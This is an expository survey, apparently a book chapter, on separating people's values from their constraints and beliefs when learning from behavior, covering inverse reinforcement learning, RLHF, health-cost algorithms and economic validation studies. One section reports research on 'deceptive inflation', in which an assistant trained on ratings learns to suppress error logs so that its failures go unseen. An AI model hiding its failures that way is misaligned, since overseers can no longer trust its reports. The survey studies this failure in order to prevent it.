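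Increasing the benefit of crossing can distinguish a penalty from a wall. If crossing saved 12 units, the walker with the penalty would cross 88% of the time, while the one facing the wall would never cross. With a penalty of 50, however, crossing would have to save 44 units for the walker to cross even once in 400 trips, and a saving that large may never occur in ordinary life. In that case, the only test is to remove the limit. If the household buys the filter once a 10-dollar loan lets it afford one, its earlier refusals were not due to dislike.

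A value learner that mistook the household's budget constraint for a penalty on filters would have no reason to suggest the loan. It might even avoid buying filters for the household with somebody else's money.

Another problem is that "constraint" in this research often means a rule that people accept, such as a speed limit, rather than a limit they would be glad to lose, such as a lack of money. Glazier and colleagues count the ability to transfer learned constraints to new settings as an advantage of their method. A self-driving car should keep to the speed limit on a new road, but an assistant that can arrange cheap credit should not keep acting as if the household had only 6 dollars. A person's actions in one setting may look the same under either kind of constraint, so the system needs to be told which limits the person would be glad to lose.

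### The belief hidden in the data

Rawat and Rust point out that methods using recorded transitions directly, without modeling how one state leads to another, still assume rational expectations. These methods treat the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever followed it in the records, so they use the average of what happened in place of what the person expected.

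In the cartridge example, a cartridge costs 4 dollars, γ is 0.9, and the household's behavior implies that buying has an advantage of 1.4 dollars over not buying. Suppose the cartridges always work, but the household can't see germs and thinks they work half the time. If v is the value to the household of a month of clean water, then 0.9 × 0.5 × v − 4 = 1.4, so v is 12 dollars. The records show clean water after every purchase, so a method of this kind solves 0.9v − 4 = 1.4 and gets 6 dollars, half the true value, even though nobody made an explicit assumption about beliefs. If a trusted laboratory then certified the cartridges, the household would start buying them almost every month, but the method would predict no change.

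Some methods separate the reward from how the world works. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. After the researchers disabled two of the robot's legs, a version trained by imitation failed completely. Another method had learned the reward along with a separate shaping term, which absorbed the effects of the original body. Using that reward, the robot learned to crawl. This separation is guaranteed only if the result of each action is certain and the reward doesn't depend on the action taken. The guarantee also covers only changes in the world, not cases where the person being observed had false beliefs about it.

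### Missing information and long plans

The essay by Steinhardt and Evans gives everyday examples of what a learner gets wrong when it assumes that people know everything. It infers that someone who walks to a closed cafe wanted a walk, and that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords wants to reset them.

Delay can also mislead a learner. In one simulation, a woman has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. Someone who planned perfectly would do it on the first day or never. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random error assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, this learner attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

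Long plans make values even harder to infer. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan could be right every day, but a few small errors in the plan's details would make its predictions less accurate than the first model's. Yet if a shortcut to the goal appeared, the first model would wrongly predict that the person would keep doing the boring work. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to what the person values, such as what happens on day 100.

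Such plans are hard to see in the available records. Companies often have brief records of many people, but a learner would need to follow each person for a long time. A website might record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam and the job that followed. People who rarely use a computer leave hardly any record, and they probably include many of the poor households whose choices are easiest to misread.

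In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that learners should represent why a person wants something, not just how much. Suppose a woman thinks a vaccination would cut her chance of flu from 20% to 5%, and avoiding flu is worth 100 to her. The vaccination is then worth 0.15 × 100, or 15. A standard learner might record only that she likes being vaccinated. A learner that also stored her belief about the vaccination and the value she places on avoiding flu could infer that she would value other ways to avoid flu, and that the vaccination would be worth nothing to her if she stopped believing it worked. The proposal has no experiment behind it, but it would suit the filter case, where the household wants the filter only for the clean water.

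### What these learners could borrow from economics

Economists separate values from circumstances by varying the circumstances at random, asking people what they believe, and recording what they can afford. Algorithms that learn values from observed actions make little use of these methods.

Random variation is plentiful in simulation. Shah and colleagues generated thousands of random maps, and their method depended on seeing the same planner at work in many of them. With real people, the methods here mostly rely on variation that occurs naturally, although researchers could sometimes introduce it themselves. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. A driver who never takes a certain shortcut may dislike it or may not know it exists. Showing the shortcut to a random sample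 of drivers would help to tell which.

Budgets would be easy to record, at least in principle. If the state includes a bank balance, the model can rule out buying a 10-dollar filter for a household with 6 dollars and no credit. Constraint inference instead tries to work out from behavior what could be read directly from a balance and a credit limit. Privacy is a good reason not to collect this information without permission, but a household that wants help with its shopping might well agree to share it.

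Surprisingly, none of the experiments in this section asked the person being observed what they believed. Evans and colleagues instead asked bystanders what Alice might have been thinking. An assistant could ask Alice whether she knew that the nearer branch was open, and a clear "yes" would rule out one of the leading explanations. People's answers can be wrong or self-serving, so the assistant should treat them as evidence rather than fact.

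A learner that considers several explanations can work out which question or experiment would be most useful. After three refusals, the odds were about three to two in favor of the doubting household over the low-value one. Suppose the learner arranges a demonstration that would raise the doubting household's belief to 0.9. That household would then refuse the filter only 3% of the time, while the low-value household would still refuse 55% of the time. A refusal after the demonstration would make low value about thirteen times as likely as doubt.

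## Learning values from ratings, clicks and records

Developers of AI systems can ask people to judge what a system did, so they seldom have to infer what people want from people's actions alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two outputs, such as two chatbot answers or two clips of a robot, and choose the better one. The developers fit a reward function to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and then train the system to produce outputs with high rewards.

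Raters don't pay for what they choose, so a shortage of cash should affect their choices much less than it affects a shopper's. Inattention still matters, as the votes on chatbot answers suggested. Beliefs matter too, because a rater's choice can depend on what they expect to happen next, how capable they think the system is, and what they think it did that they couldn't see.

### What raters expect to happen next

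The original form of RLHF scores a clip by adding up the rewards for what happens in it. On this view, someone comparing two clips of a chess game takes no account of who is about to win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, find this implausible, and point to an early RLHF experiment in which the learned rewards reflected later rewards that raters anticipated. They propose a different score:

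score = rewards during the clip + expected value of the situation at its end.

The log odds of choosing one clip over another equal the difference between their scores. The last term contains the rater's beliefs about the future, which can be wrong.

The filter cartridge from earlier shows how this separates goals from beliefs. A cartridge costs 4 dollars, a month of clean water is worth 6 dollars, and next month's benefits count for 0.9 of their full amount. Suppose two raters share these values and watch clips of an assistant that shops for a household. One thinks cartridges always work, and the other thinks they work half the time.

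| First clip | Second clip | Log odds of choosing the first, trusting rater | Log odds of choosing the first, doubting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant buys a cartridge | Assistant buys nothing | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Assistant buys a cartridge | A neighbor gives the household the same cartridge | −4 | −4 |
| A month of clean water, after which the cartridge is worn out | A month of dirty water, with a worn-out cartridge | 6 | 6 |

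A learner that ignored the future and was given only the first comparison would infer that the trusting rater enjoys buying cartridges and the doubting rater dislikes it. Knox and colleagues proposed an approach that accounts for the future but assumes that raters understand how the world works. A learner using this approach would assume the doubting rater knows that cartridges work, so it would solve 0.9v − 4 = −1.3 and infer that this rater values a month of clean water at 3 dollars, half the true figure.

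In the other two comparisons, both clips end in the same situation, so expectations about the future cancel and the raters agree. From these, the learner can infer the cost of 4 dollars and the value of 6. It can then use the first comparison to work out that the trusting rater expects a new cartridge to bring 5.4 dollars of benefit, while the doubting rater expects 2.7. A cartridge that is certain to work would bring 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 dollars, so the trusting rater must put the probability that it works at 1, and the doubting rater at 0.5.

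A rater can directly compare a month that starts with clean water and one that starts with dirty water, which reveals more than watching the household could. The household chooses between actions in whatever situation it is in, but it never chooses which situation to start in. This is why reward shaping did not change its behavior.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers the rater's goals under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes how the rater ranks complete futures. The second is that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine following it, and that they imagine the future the same way after every clip. The rater must also expect the effects of any clip to fade eventually, so the result doesn't cover someone who thinks a single mistake could do permanent damage. This is a problem for anyone who wants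 to use the method for safety.

The test used two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the shared goal from either rater, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. It learned faster when both clips ended on the same square. The raters' choices followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the test shows that the method can work but not whether people choose this way.

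The method does little harm if raters ignore the future, because the learner will then estimate the end values as zero. Ignoring end values when raters do consider them is worse. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another 0.5, but the first action's clip ends in a state the rater values at 1 and the second's ends in a state the rater values at −1. The rater will choose the first clip about 82% of the time. A learner that ignores endings will rank the actions wrongly if it sees this pair often enough, so its conclusions depend on which clips the designer happened to pair.

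### What raters think the system can do

What happens after a clip ends also depends on how capable the system is. A short road along a cliff, for example, is a good route only if the driver is skilled enough to stay on it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's beliefs about the system's capability change their ratings.

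They recruited 259 people and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking smoothly, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car did it badly, and the other showed slower driving with more room for error.

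People who had seen the crash leaned more toward the slower clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and people who saw no video did not differ detectably from either group. The researchers discarded a lot of data. They analyzed 46 people per group after attention checks and balancing, and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence.

The crash video may have made accidents vivid, so that people gave safety more weight whatever they thought of this car. Participants' written comments about the car were more critical after the crash, which suggests that their beliefs about it also changed. Showing another group a crash by a different car would help to separate the two effects.

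Dandekar and colleagues also argue that raters should hold whichever beliefs lead, through their ratings, to the best-performing system. If a system will never drive perfectly, ratings that assume perfect driving may lead it to drive along the cliff. The researchers illustrate this with simulated raters and an agent that crosses a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent makes a random move some of the time, and the raters may be wrong about how often. The table gives the agent's average score after training.

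| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

The correct assumption gave the best score for three of the four agents. In this grid, at least, underrating a capable agent did far more harm than overrating a clumsy one. Assuming 30% random moves lowered the score for the perfect agent by more than 6 points, while assuming perfection lowered the scores for the two clumsiest agents by only about 0.4 and 1.1 points.

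The practical advice is to tell raters about a system's known limits and show them its recent behavior as training goes on. This makes sense for training one particular system, but it is less suitable for learning what people value. A rater who marks down the short cliff road because the car is clumsy doesn't object to short trips. If the next version of the car drives well, training it on the old ratings will still make it take the long way round. A developer who wants to reuse ratings for later systems should also record what raters believed about the original one, so that a learner can correct for those beliefs.

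### What raters cannot see

Raters may see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. A failed installation then leaves nothing in the log, as if the assistant had never tried.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because somebody has to discover it later. Not trying is worth 0, and installations succeed half the time. Trying openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 0. But a rater who thinks an empty log has only a 10% chance of concealing a failure will value it at −0.6. To that rater, hiding errors is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−0.6), or 2.7, so training on the ratings produces an assistant that hides its errors. Hiding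 errors would lose its advantage over trying openly only if the rater thought that at least five in six empty logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Raters who are too suspicious cause a different fault, *overjustification*, in which the system wastes effort proving that it did well. If a rater assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, training will favor an assistant that prints pages of unwanted output. Lang and colleagues compare such an assistant to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They also prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and perfect training on the ratings selects an inferior system over the best one, the inferior system must have at least one of the two faults.

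A learner that is given the rater's beliefs can infer values more accurately. In the example, it can treat the −0.6 as a rating of a 10% chance of hidden failure and a 90% chance of not trying. If it is also given that not trying is worth 0, it can infer that a hidden failure is worth −6, although the rater has never seen one.

Some ambiguity can remain even when training allows for the rater's beliefs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. The same ratings could come from a rater who highly values success with errors suppressed. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best behavior, while training that allowed for the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory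 predicted that the ratings would not be enough to identify the best behavior.

These simulations gave the learner the rater's exact beliefs. No real rater has a probability for every sequence of events that might have produced a log, and nobody could write all those probabilities down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs using features, such as how scary a story is or whether a program has a security hole. Each feature's value is multiplied by how much of that feature the rater thinks an output has, and the rater's score for the output is the sum of these products.

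In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. The stories contain rule-breaking (b), non-linear storytelling (n), scariness (s) and moral lessons (m) in different amounts, and her ratings give four equations:

b + m = −3, n + m = 1, s + m = 0, 3n + 2m = 4.

The second and fourth give m = −1 and n = 2, and the others then give b = −2 and s = 1. Alice likes scary, non-linear stories and dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking. With these values, a learner can predict her rating of any other story whose features it knows.

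Inferring values from ratings fails if the rater never notices one of the features. Suppose an engineer gives 3 to a working program and also gives 3 to one with a security hole that the engineer missed. If the engineer missed every hole in the sample, the ratings are consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive one. Adding one program with an obvious hole would solve the problem. If the engineer rates it −7 instead of 3, a hole must be worth −10, and the learner can apply that value to the subtle holes, provided it can detect them and identify which ones the engineer missed.

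Lang and Forré show that the learner does not need to know the rater's list of features. A larger list works if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the rater's list allows, and if the ratings still leave only one answer. They suggest taking the list from the internal features of a large AI model. However, a longer list usually needs more varied ratings to determine all its values. The work is also theoretical and includes no experiment on real raters.

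### Health spending and health need

Many systems learn from records that people left while doing something else. American health systems, for example, use algorithms to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care.

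The hospital automatically considered patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm counted low spending as good health.

This doesn't show up in average spending. Black patients cost slightly more than White patients, at 8,442 dollars a year compared with 7,540. But they had 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 1.2, so spending per illness was roughly 4,400 dollars for Black patients and 6,300 for White patients. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Lack of insurance can't be the explanation, because everyone in the sample had commercial insurance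 or Medicare. A designer who recorded insurance status and assumed it fully accounted for access to care would have missed the problem.

Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains that the researchers estimated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They also tried changing what the algorithm predicts. According to a summary of the work by Obermeyer and colleagues, an algorithm that no longer uses cost as a stand-in for need eliminates the racial bias in predicting who needs extra care. "Eliminates" may be too strong, since a count of diagnosed illnesses also depends on who gets to see a doctor. Still, changing the target addresses the source of the problem without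 requiring a model of how access affects spending.

Cost was not an effective stand-in for health, although it had looked like one by some measures of accuracy. The researchers could tell because they had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings to compare it with. A company that uses clicks to infer what its users want usually has no comparable data to check its inferences against.

### Predicting clicks and inferring wants

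Kleinberg and colleagues' inversion problem, the gap between predicting behavior and knowing what lies behind it, covers both cases. The Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences suggests adding people's circumstances to the model, and gives the example of academics deciding whether to review another paper:

log odds of accepting = interest in the paper − λ × papers already assigned,

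where λ measures how much each extra paper puts a reviewer off. Suppose two reviewers both have an interest of 2, and λ is 0.5. The one with a single paper accepts 82% of the time, and the one with six papers accepts 27% of the time. A system that leaves out workload will estimate their interest at 1.5 and −1. While the workloads stay the same, its predicted acceptance rates will be exactly right. The mistake will come to light if somebody takes five papers off the busy reviewer, who will then start to accept 82% of the time.

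Clicks work the same way. A video site may learn to predict a user's midnight clicks on short, silly clips almost perfectly. Those predictions describe what the user does when tired. If the site concludes that the user wants silly clips and fills the morning page with them too, the user may still click because little else is on offer, and those clicks will seem to support the conclusion.

A company can reduce the problem by observing the same users in different circumstances, or by asking them the next day which videos were worth their time. The course recommends collecting stated preferences along with behavior, and setting a minimum amount of data for each group of users so that people with little free time do not drop out of the sample. Setting this minimum means collecting more data for the same overall accuracy.

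### A language model's beliefs and priorities

When a language model makes a bad recommendation, its users have to work out whether it has the facts wrong or weighs outcomes differently than they do. Suppose a doctor considers missing an illness four times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor should then diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a model declares a patient with a 40% risk healthy, it may have estimated the risk at 10%, or it may have estimated the risk correctly but treated a missed illness as less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. As with the two biased doctors in the earlier simulation, better information would help only in the first case.

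Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate a model's values from its beliefs by asking for the beliefs. They ask the model how likely a patient is to have a condition, and separately ask it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Then they find the relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explain its decisions, given its stated probabilities. They also ask the model what penalties it would use. They tested this on four diagnostic tasks, including heart disease and fever in children, using models that newer ones have since overtaken.

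| Model | Decisions that match the costs fitted to its choices | Decisions that match the costs it reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. But the reported costs did badly even without that comparison. Random guessing among three options would match a third of decisions, which is more than the lowest figure in the table. Asking a model about its priorities is therefore a poor way to predict how it will act.

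Yamin and colleagues also tried to change one component at a time. When they told models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, though some moved too little, some too much and some the wrong way. Giving models the correct probabilities should have changed only their beliefs, but the models also became less willing to defer, as if deferring had become more costly. Predictions that held the costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. Allowing for the change in costs raised the correlation to 0.75, but that calculation uses decisions the models made after receiving the probabilities, so it is more an explanation than a prediction. Similarly, a loan offer meant to ease households' budget constraints also changes their beliefs if they take it as a sign that the filter works.

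The method assumes that models act on the probabilities they state. Random errors in those probabilities hardly affected the results. A consistent error would matter more, because if a model stated higher risks than it acted on, the method would underestimate the weight that model gives to missed illnesses. Some models also deferred almost every time, so their decisions provide little evidence of how they would weigh a missed illness against a false alarm.

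A similar design could test whether a model that advises households mistakes poverty for indifference. Researchers could describe a household that turned down a 10-dollar water filter, vary only its bank balance, and ask the model how much the household values clean water and whether to offer it a loan. If the model gave the same answers whether the household had 6 dollars or 6,000, it would be ignoring their circumstances.

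## Checking whether the separation worked

A model that gives different answers for a household with 6 dollars and one with 6,000 at least takes cash into account, but it may correct for cash by the wrong amount. A good fit to past choices doesn't show that the correction is right, because researchers usually revise a model until it fits. The most demanding check is to lift a constraint or correct a belief and see whether the model predicted what people then did.

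### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

In 1997 Mexico began a program called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families for sending their children to school. It began as an experiment in which 320 randomly chosen villages received the payments and 186 did not. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model of schooling and childbearing to families in the control villages, and to families in the other villages before any payments arrived, then used it to predict the effects of the payments. The published version is *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), but the figures below come from the 2003 version.

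None of these families had ever received a subsidy, so Todd and Wolpin used children's wages to estimate its effect. If a child could earn 600 pesos a month, going to school costs the family 600 pesos, and a subsidy of 200 reduces that cost to 400. Families whose children could earn less therefore give some idea of how others would respond to a subsidy. If the model had attributed school absences to a low opinion of school when families actually needed the child's wage, its predicted response would have been too small.

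| Children aged 12 to 15 | Predicted attendance with subsidy | Actual attendance with subsidy | Predicted effect | Effect in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9% | 74.4% | 10.1 points | 7.9 to 11.5 points |
| Boys | 77.1% | 76.3% | 9.9 points | 3.1 to 6.8 points |

The last column gives ranges because there are three ways to make the comparison: with the control villages, with the same villages a year earlier, or with both.

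The attendance figures match almost perfectly, but the match is misleading for boys. Boys' attendance in the control villages rose from 68.8% to 72.5% without any subsidy, while the model predicted no rise. Its prediction of boys' attendance with the subsidy was therefore nearly right because it attributed to the subsidy an increase that would probably have happened anyway. Future tests of this kind should compare the predicted change with the actual change, since two errors can cancel and produce a correct level.

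The model also did badly for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school. It overpredicted their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. These groups were small, with 66 girls and 96 boys. Even the good result for girls was partly luck, because with 223 girls in the sample, chance alone could easily move actual attendance by 5 points.

Passing this test supports some parts of the model more than others. Todd and Wolpin also simulated a payment of 5,000 pesos a year with no attendance requirement, and predicted that it would raise schooling only about a fifth as much as the subsidy. But the experiment never offered unconditional cash. The model assumes that families can't save or borrow, and its estimates imply that an extra peso is worth almost as much to a family in a good year as in a bad one. If cash shortages matter more than these estimates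 imply, unconditional payments could raise schooling more than the model predicts, and the successful forecast for girls would not have revealed the mistake.

Todd and Wolpin also had to assume that a peso of subsidy affects a family in the same way as a peso of a child's wages. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, avoided this assumption by estimating their model with data from the experiment itself. As a result, they could no longer use the families who received the subsidy as an independent test of the model.

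### Estimates that should stay the same

If nobody can run an experiment, an observer can look for times when a constraint eases by itself, such as a household's budget on payday. The household's values should not change that day, so an estimate of them shouldn't either.

In the four-group filter experiment, the log odds of buying were θ × belief − λ × price. Suppose households with a belief of 0.8 buy the 10-dollar filter 73% of the time before payday and 95% of the time after it. An analyst who ignores cash and sets λ at 0.1 throughout will value a working filter at 25 dollars before payday and 50 dollars after. The value of clean water did not double overnight, so the analyst has evidently left something out. The same test works before and after a harvest or a change in a website's layout. If an item's estimated value falls when the item moves down the page, the estimate includes the effect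 of its position.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A household that is short of cash all year would give a steady estimate of 25 dollars even if the separation hadn't worked. Some wants also change with the season, since clean water may matter more when the rains bring disease. Randomly assigning people to be surveyed before or after payday, as the American payday study did, avoids most of this problem.

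Each confound tends to leave a different symptom, which suggests what to test.

| Confound | Symptom in the data | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash or credit | Purchases rise after payday or harvest | Offer loans to a random group, and show the repayments when people decide |
| Exposure to risk | People with some savings still refuse gambles that are good on average, especially if they have little else to fall back on | Give a random group free insurance against the outcome they fear, with and without cash |
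| Limited attention | Choices follow position in a list, or people can't describe a feature they supposedly chose | Randomly change what stands out, and ask what people noticed |
| Mistaken beliefs | Stated probabilities differ from the true ones | Inform a random group, then ask for their probabilities again |
| Low income | Poorer people offer less money but as much time or effort | Ask people to trade the good against time or other outcomes instead of money |
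| Wants adapted to hardship | People show little interest in things they have never had | Offer a free trial, then a choice between the good and its price in cash |
| Wrong model of choice | No single set of values fits all the choices | Predict the effect of a change that the model has not seen |

The symptoms overlap. For example, a shortage of cash can look like inattention. The tests in the last column are therefore more reliable than the symptoms, although the last two confounds are hard to identify even with a test.

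### Finding the data that matter most

Some assumptions are too expensive to test, but an analyst can still work out how much harm each would do if it were wrong. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro published a measure for this in 2017. It calculates how far an estimate would move if something outside the model had slightly distorted one feature of the data. For small distortions,

change in estimate ≈ sum of (sensitivity to each feature × distortion of that feature).

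If G is the matrix describing how the model's predictions change with its unknowns, and W is the matrix of weights that the fit gives the features, then the sensitivities of the unknowns are (G′WG)⁻¹G′W.

In the filter experiment, the features are the log odds of buying in the four groups. Fitting them by least squares with equal weights gives a value of 50 dollars for a household with a loan. The table shows how that figure changes if one group's log odds are 0.1 too high.

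| Group | Approximate change in the 50-dollar estimate |
|---|---|
| Belief 0.2, no loan | +1.25 dollars |
| Belief 0.8, no loan | −1.25 dollars |
| Belief 0.2, loan | +3.75 dollars |
| Belief 0.8, loan | +1.25 dollars |

The doubting households with a loan affect the estimate three times as much as any other group. If 52.5% of them bought instead of 50%, perhaps because a few wanted to please the lender, the estimate would rise by nearly 4 dollars. Researchers with money for one extra round of interviews should interview this group. But the measure can't show whether the distortion exists, and it becomes inaccurate when distortions are large.

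### Harmless and harmful errors in the model of choice

A model can also be wrong about how people turn wants into choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions on how far a person can depart from each standard model before a learner draws false conclusions. The household that buys a 4-dollar cartridge every month for clean water worth 6 dollars shows why the kind of error matters.

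Misjudging how reliably people choose can be harmless. Suppose the household's β is 2 and the learner assumes 1. If the learner infers both the cost of a cartridge and the value of clean water from behavior, for instance by watching the household before and after the town installs piped water, both numbers come out twice as large as they should. Their ratio is still right, and so is every ranking. (This works only if the learner infers both. If it fixes the cost at 4 dollars, it will value the water at about 7.56 dollars.)

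An error in the discount factor is harder to escape. The household gives next month's benefits 0.9 of their full weight, but suppose the learner assumes 0.5. To explain why the household pays in 80% of months, the learner has to solve 0.5v − 4 = 1.4, which gives v = 10.8 dollars. If a vendor then offered a month of clean water, delivered today, for 8 dollars, the learner would recommend buying it, even though the household values it at only 6 dollars.

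Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic. The cash-short household is an example, because the learner treats the filter as something the household could have bought.

How much harm a *small* error can do is less clear. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result covers choices from a continuous range, such as naming an exact price. For any assumed model and any set of data, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. Suppose the only data point is an offer of $7.31. The person might be unusually likely to name exactly that price, for reasons the model leaves out, and match the model everywhere else.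 One exact price is such a small part of the range that the person's overall behavior hardly differs from the model. But the learner infers the reward from that price alone, so the quirk can make the result completely wrong.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirks have to fall on precisely the choices that the learner happened to observe. Their optimistic result is

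average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the divergence measures how much the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's, and c measures how sharply the choices distinguish one reward from another. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. The result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes some action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. Most simple choices satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem that doesn't. They also assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right.

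Researchers tested the optimistic result on a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft but tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of them from a near-perfect pilot toward an imitation of how they played. This is encouraging, but the test had only one unknown, and the researchers moved the model straight toward the right answer, which they couldn't do if they were guessing at the bias.

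The guarantee can also be very loose. If a person has false beliefs about what actions lead to, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in beliefs / (1 − γ)².

For the household that values clean water at 12 dollars and thinks cartridges work half the time, this gives a limit of 4,800, while the actual divergence is about 0.85. So the theorem is a reason to keep improving models of choice, but it seldom shows that a particular model is good enough.

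It is even less reassuring about poverty. A learner that ignores cash expects the household that is short of cash to buy the filter almost every time, but the household never does. Leaving out a budget is a large error, and neither theorem gives any reason to think large errors are safe.

### Predictions that hold anyway

An observer can sometimes predict behavior without settling what people value. For example, a subsidy of 1 dollar per cartridge had the same predicted effect under every reward that fit the household's behavior. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which other predictions have this property. Predictions about adding a known amount to a payoff have it, and so, in general, do predictions about removing an option. Predictions about changing an unknown payoff by a percentage, or about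 changing the consequences of actions, usually don't have it unless the analyst has further information about the payoffs.

Their example is a firm that decides each year whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9, staying in has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving recovers 10. One analyst assumes that leaving recovers nothing, and must conclude that the firm is *paid* 0.5 to enter. Another assumes there is no fixed cost, and estimates an entry cost of 113.5. Both models fit the firm's behavior perfectly. The table shows the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

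| Policy | True model | Analyst who assumes leaving recovers nothing | Analyst who assumes no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry cost falls by 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost falls by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The two policies are the same, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But 10% of 113.5 is a large subsidy, and 10% off a payment of 0.5 is a small tax.

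An observer can safely analyze a 10% discount on the filter's listed price because everybody knows the price. A program that halves the trouble of installing the filter can't be analyzed safely unless somebody measures that trouble. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also find that an observer generally can't predict how one group would behave with another group's preferences. For example, choices alone generally aren't enough to predict what a poor household would do if it wanted what rich households want.

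The problem also arises with real data. A study of American farmland compared a standard model with one that used land prices to avoid an arbitrary assumption about the cost of switching between land uses. The two models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but their predictions for higher fertilizer costs differed even in the direction of the response. Even a correct prediction of behavior is not always enough to work out whether people end up better off.

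### Reporting a range

When the data leave several answers open, an analyst can report all of them. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for a wide class of models. The analyst states only the restrictions that seem safe, for example that a cost can't be negative, and a computer searches every set of payoffs that fits both the data and the restrictions. The smallest and largest results are the bounds on the answer.

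Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues applied this to 64 Colombian textile producers. An earlier study had ranked three export subsidies by the revenue they generated per peso spent, and put subsidies for the cost of entering foreign markets last. The ranking still held without several of the study's assumptions, but it depended on the assumption that a firm recovers the same amount on leaving a market in all conditions. Without that assumption, the entry subsidy could be the best of the three, so a government choosing between them would know to check whether that amount varies.

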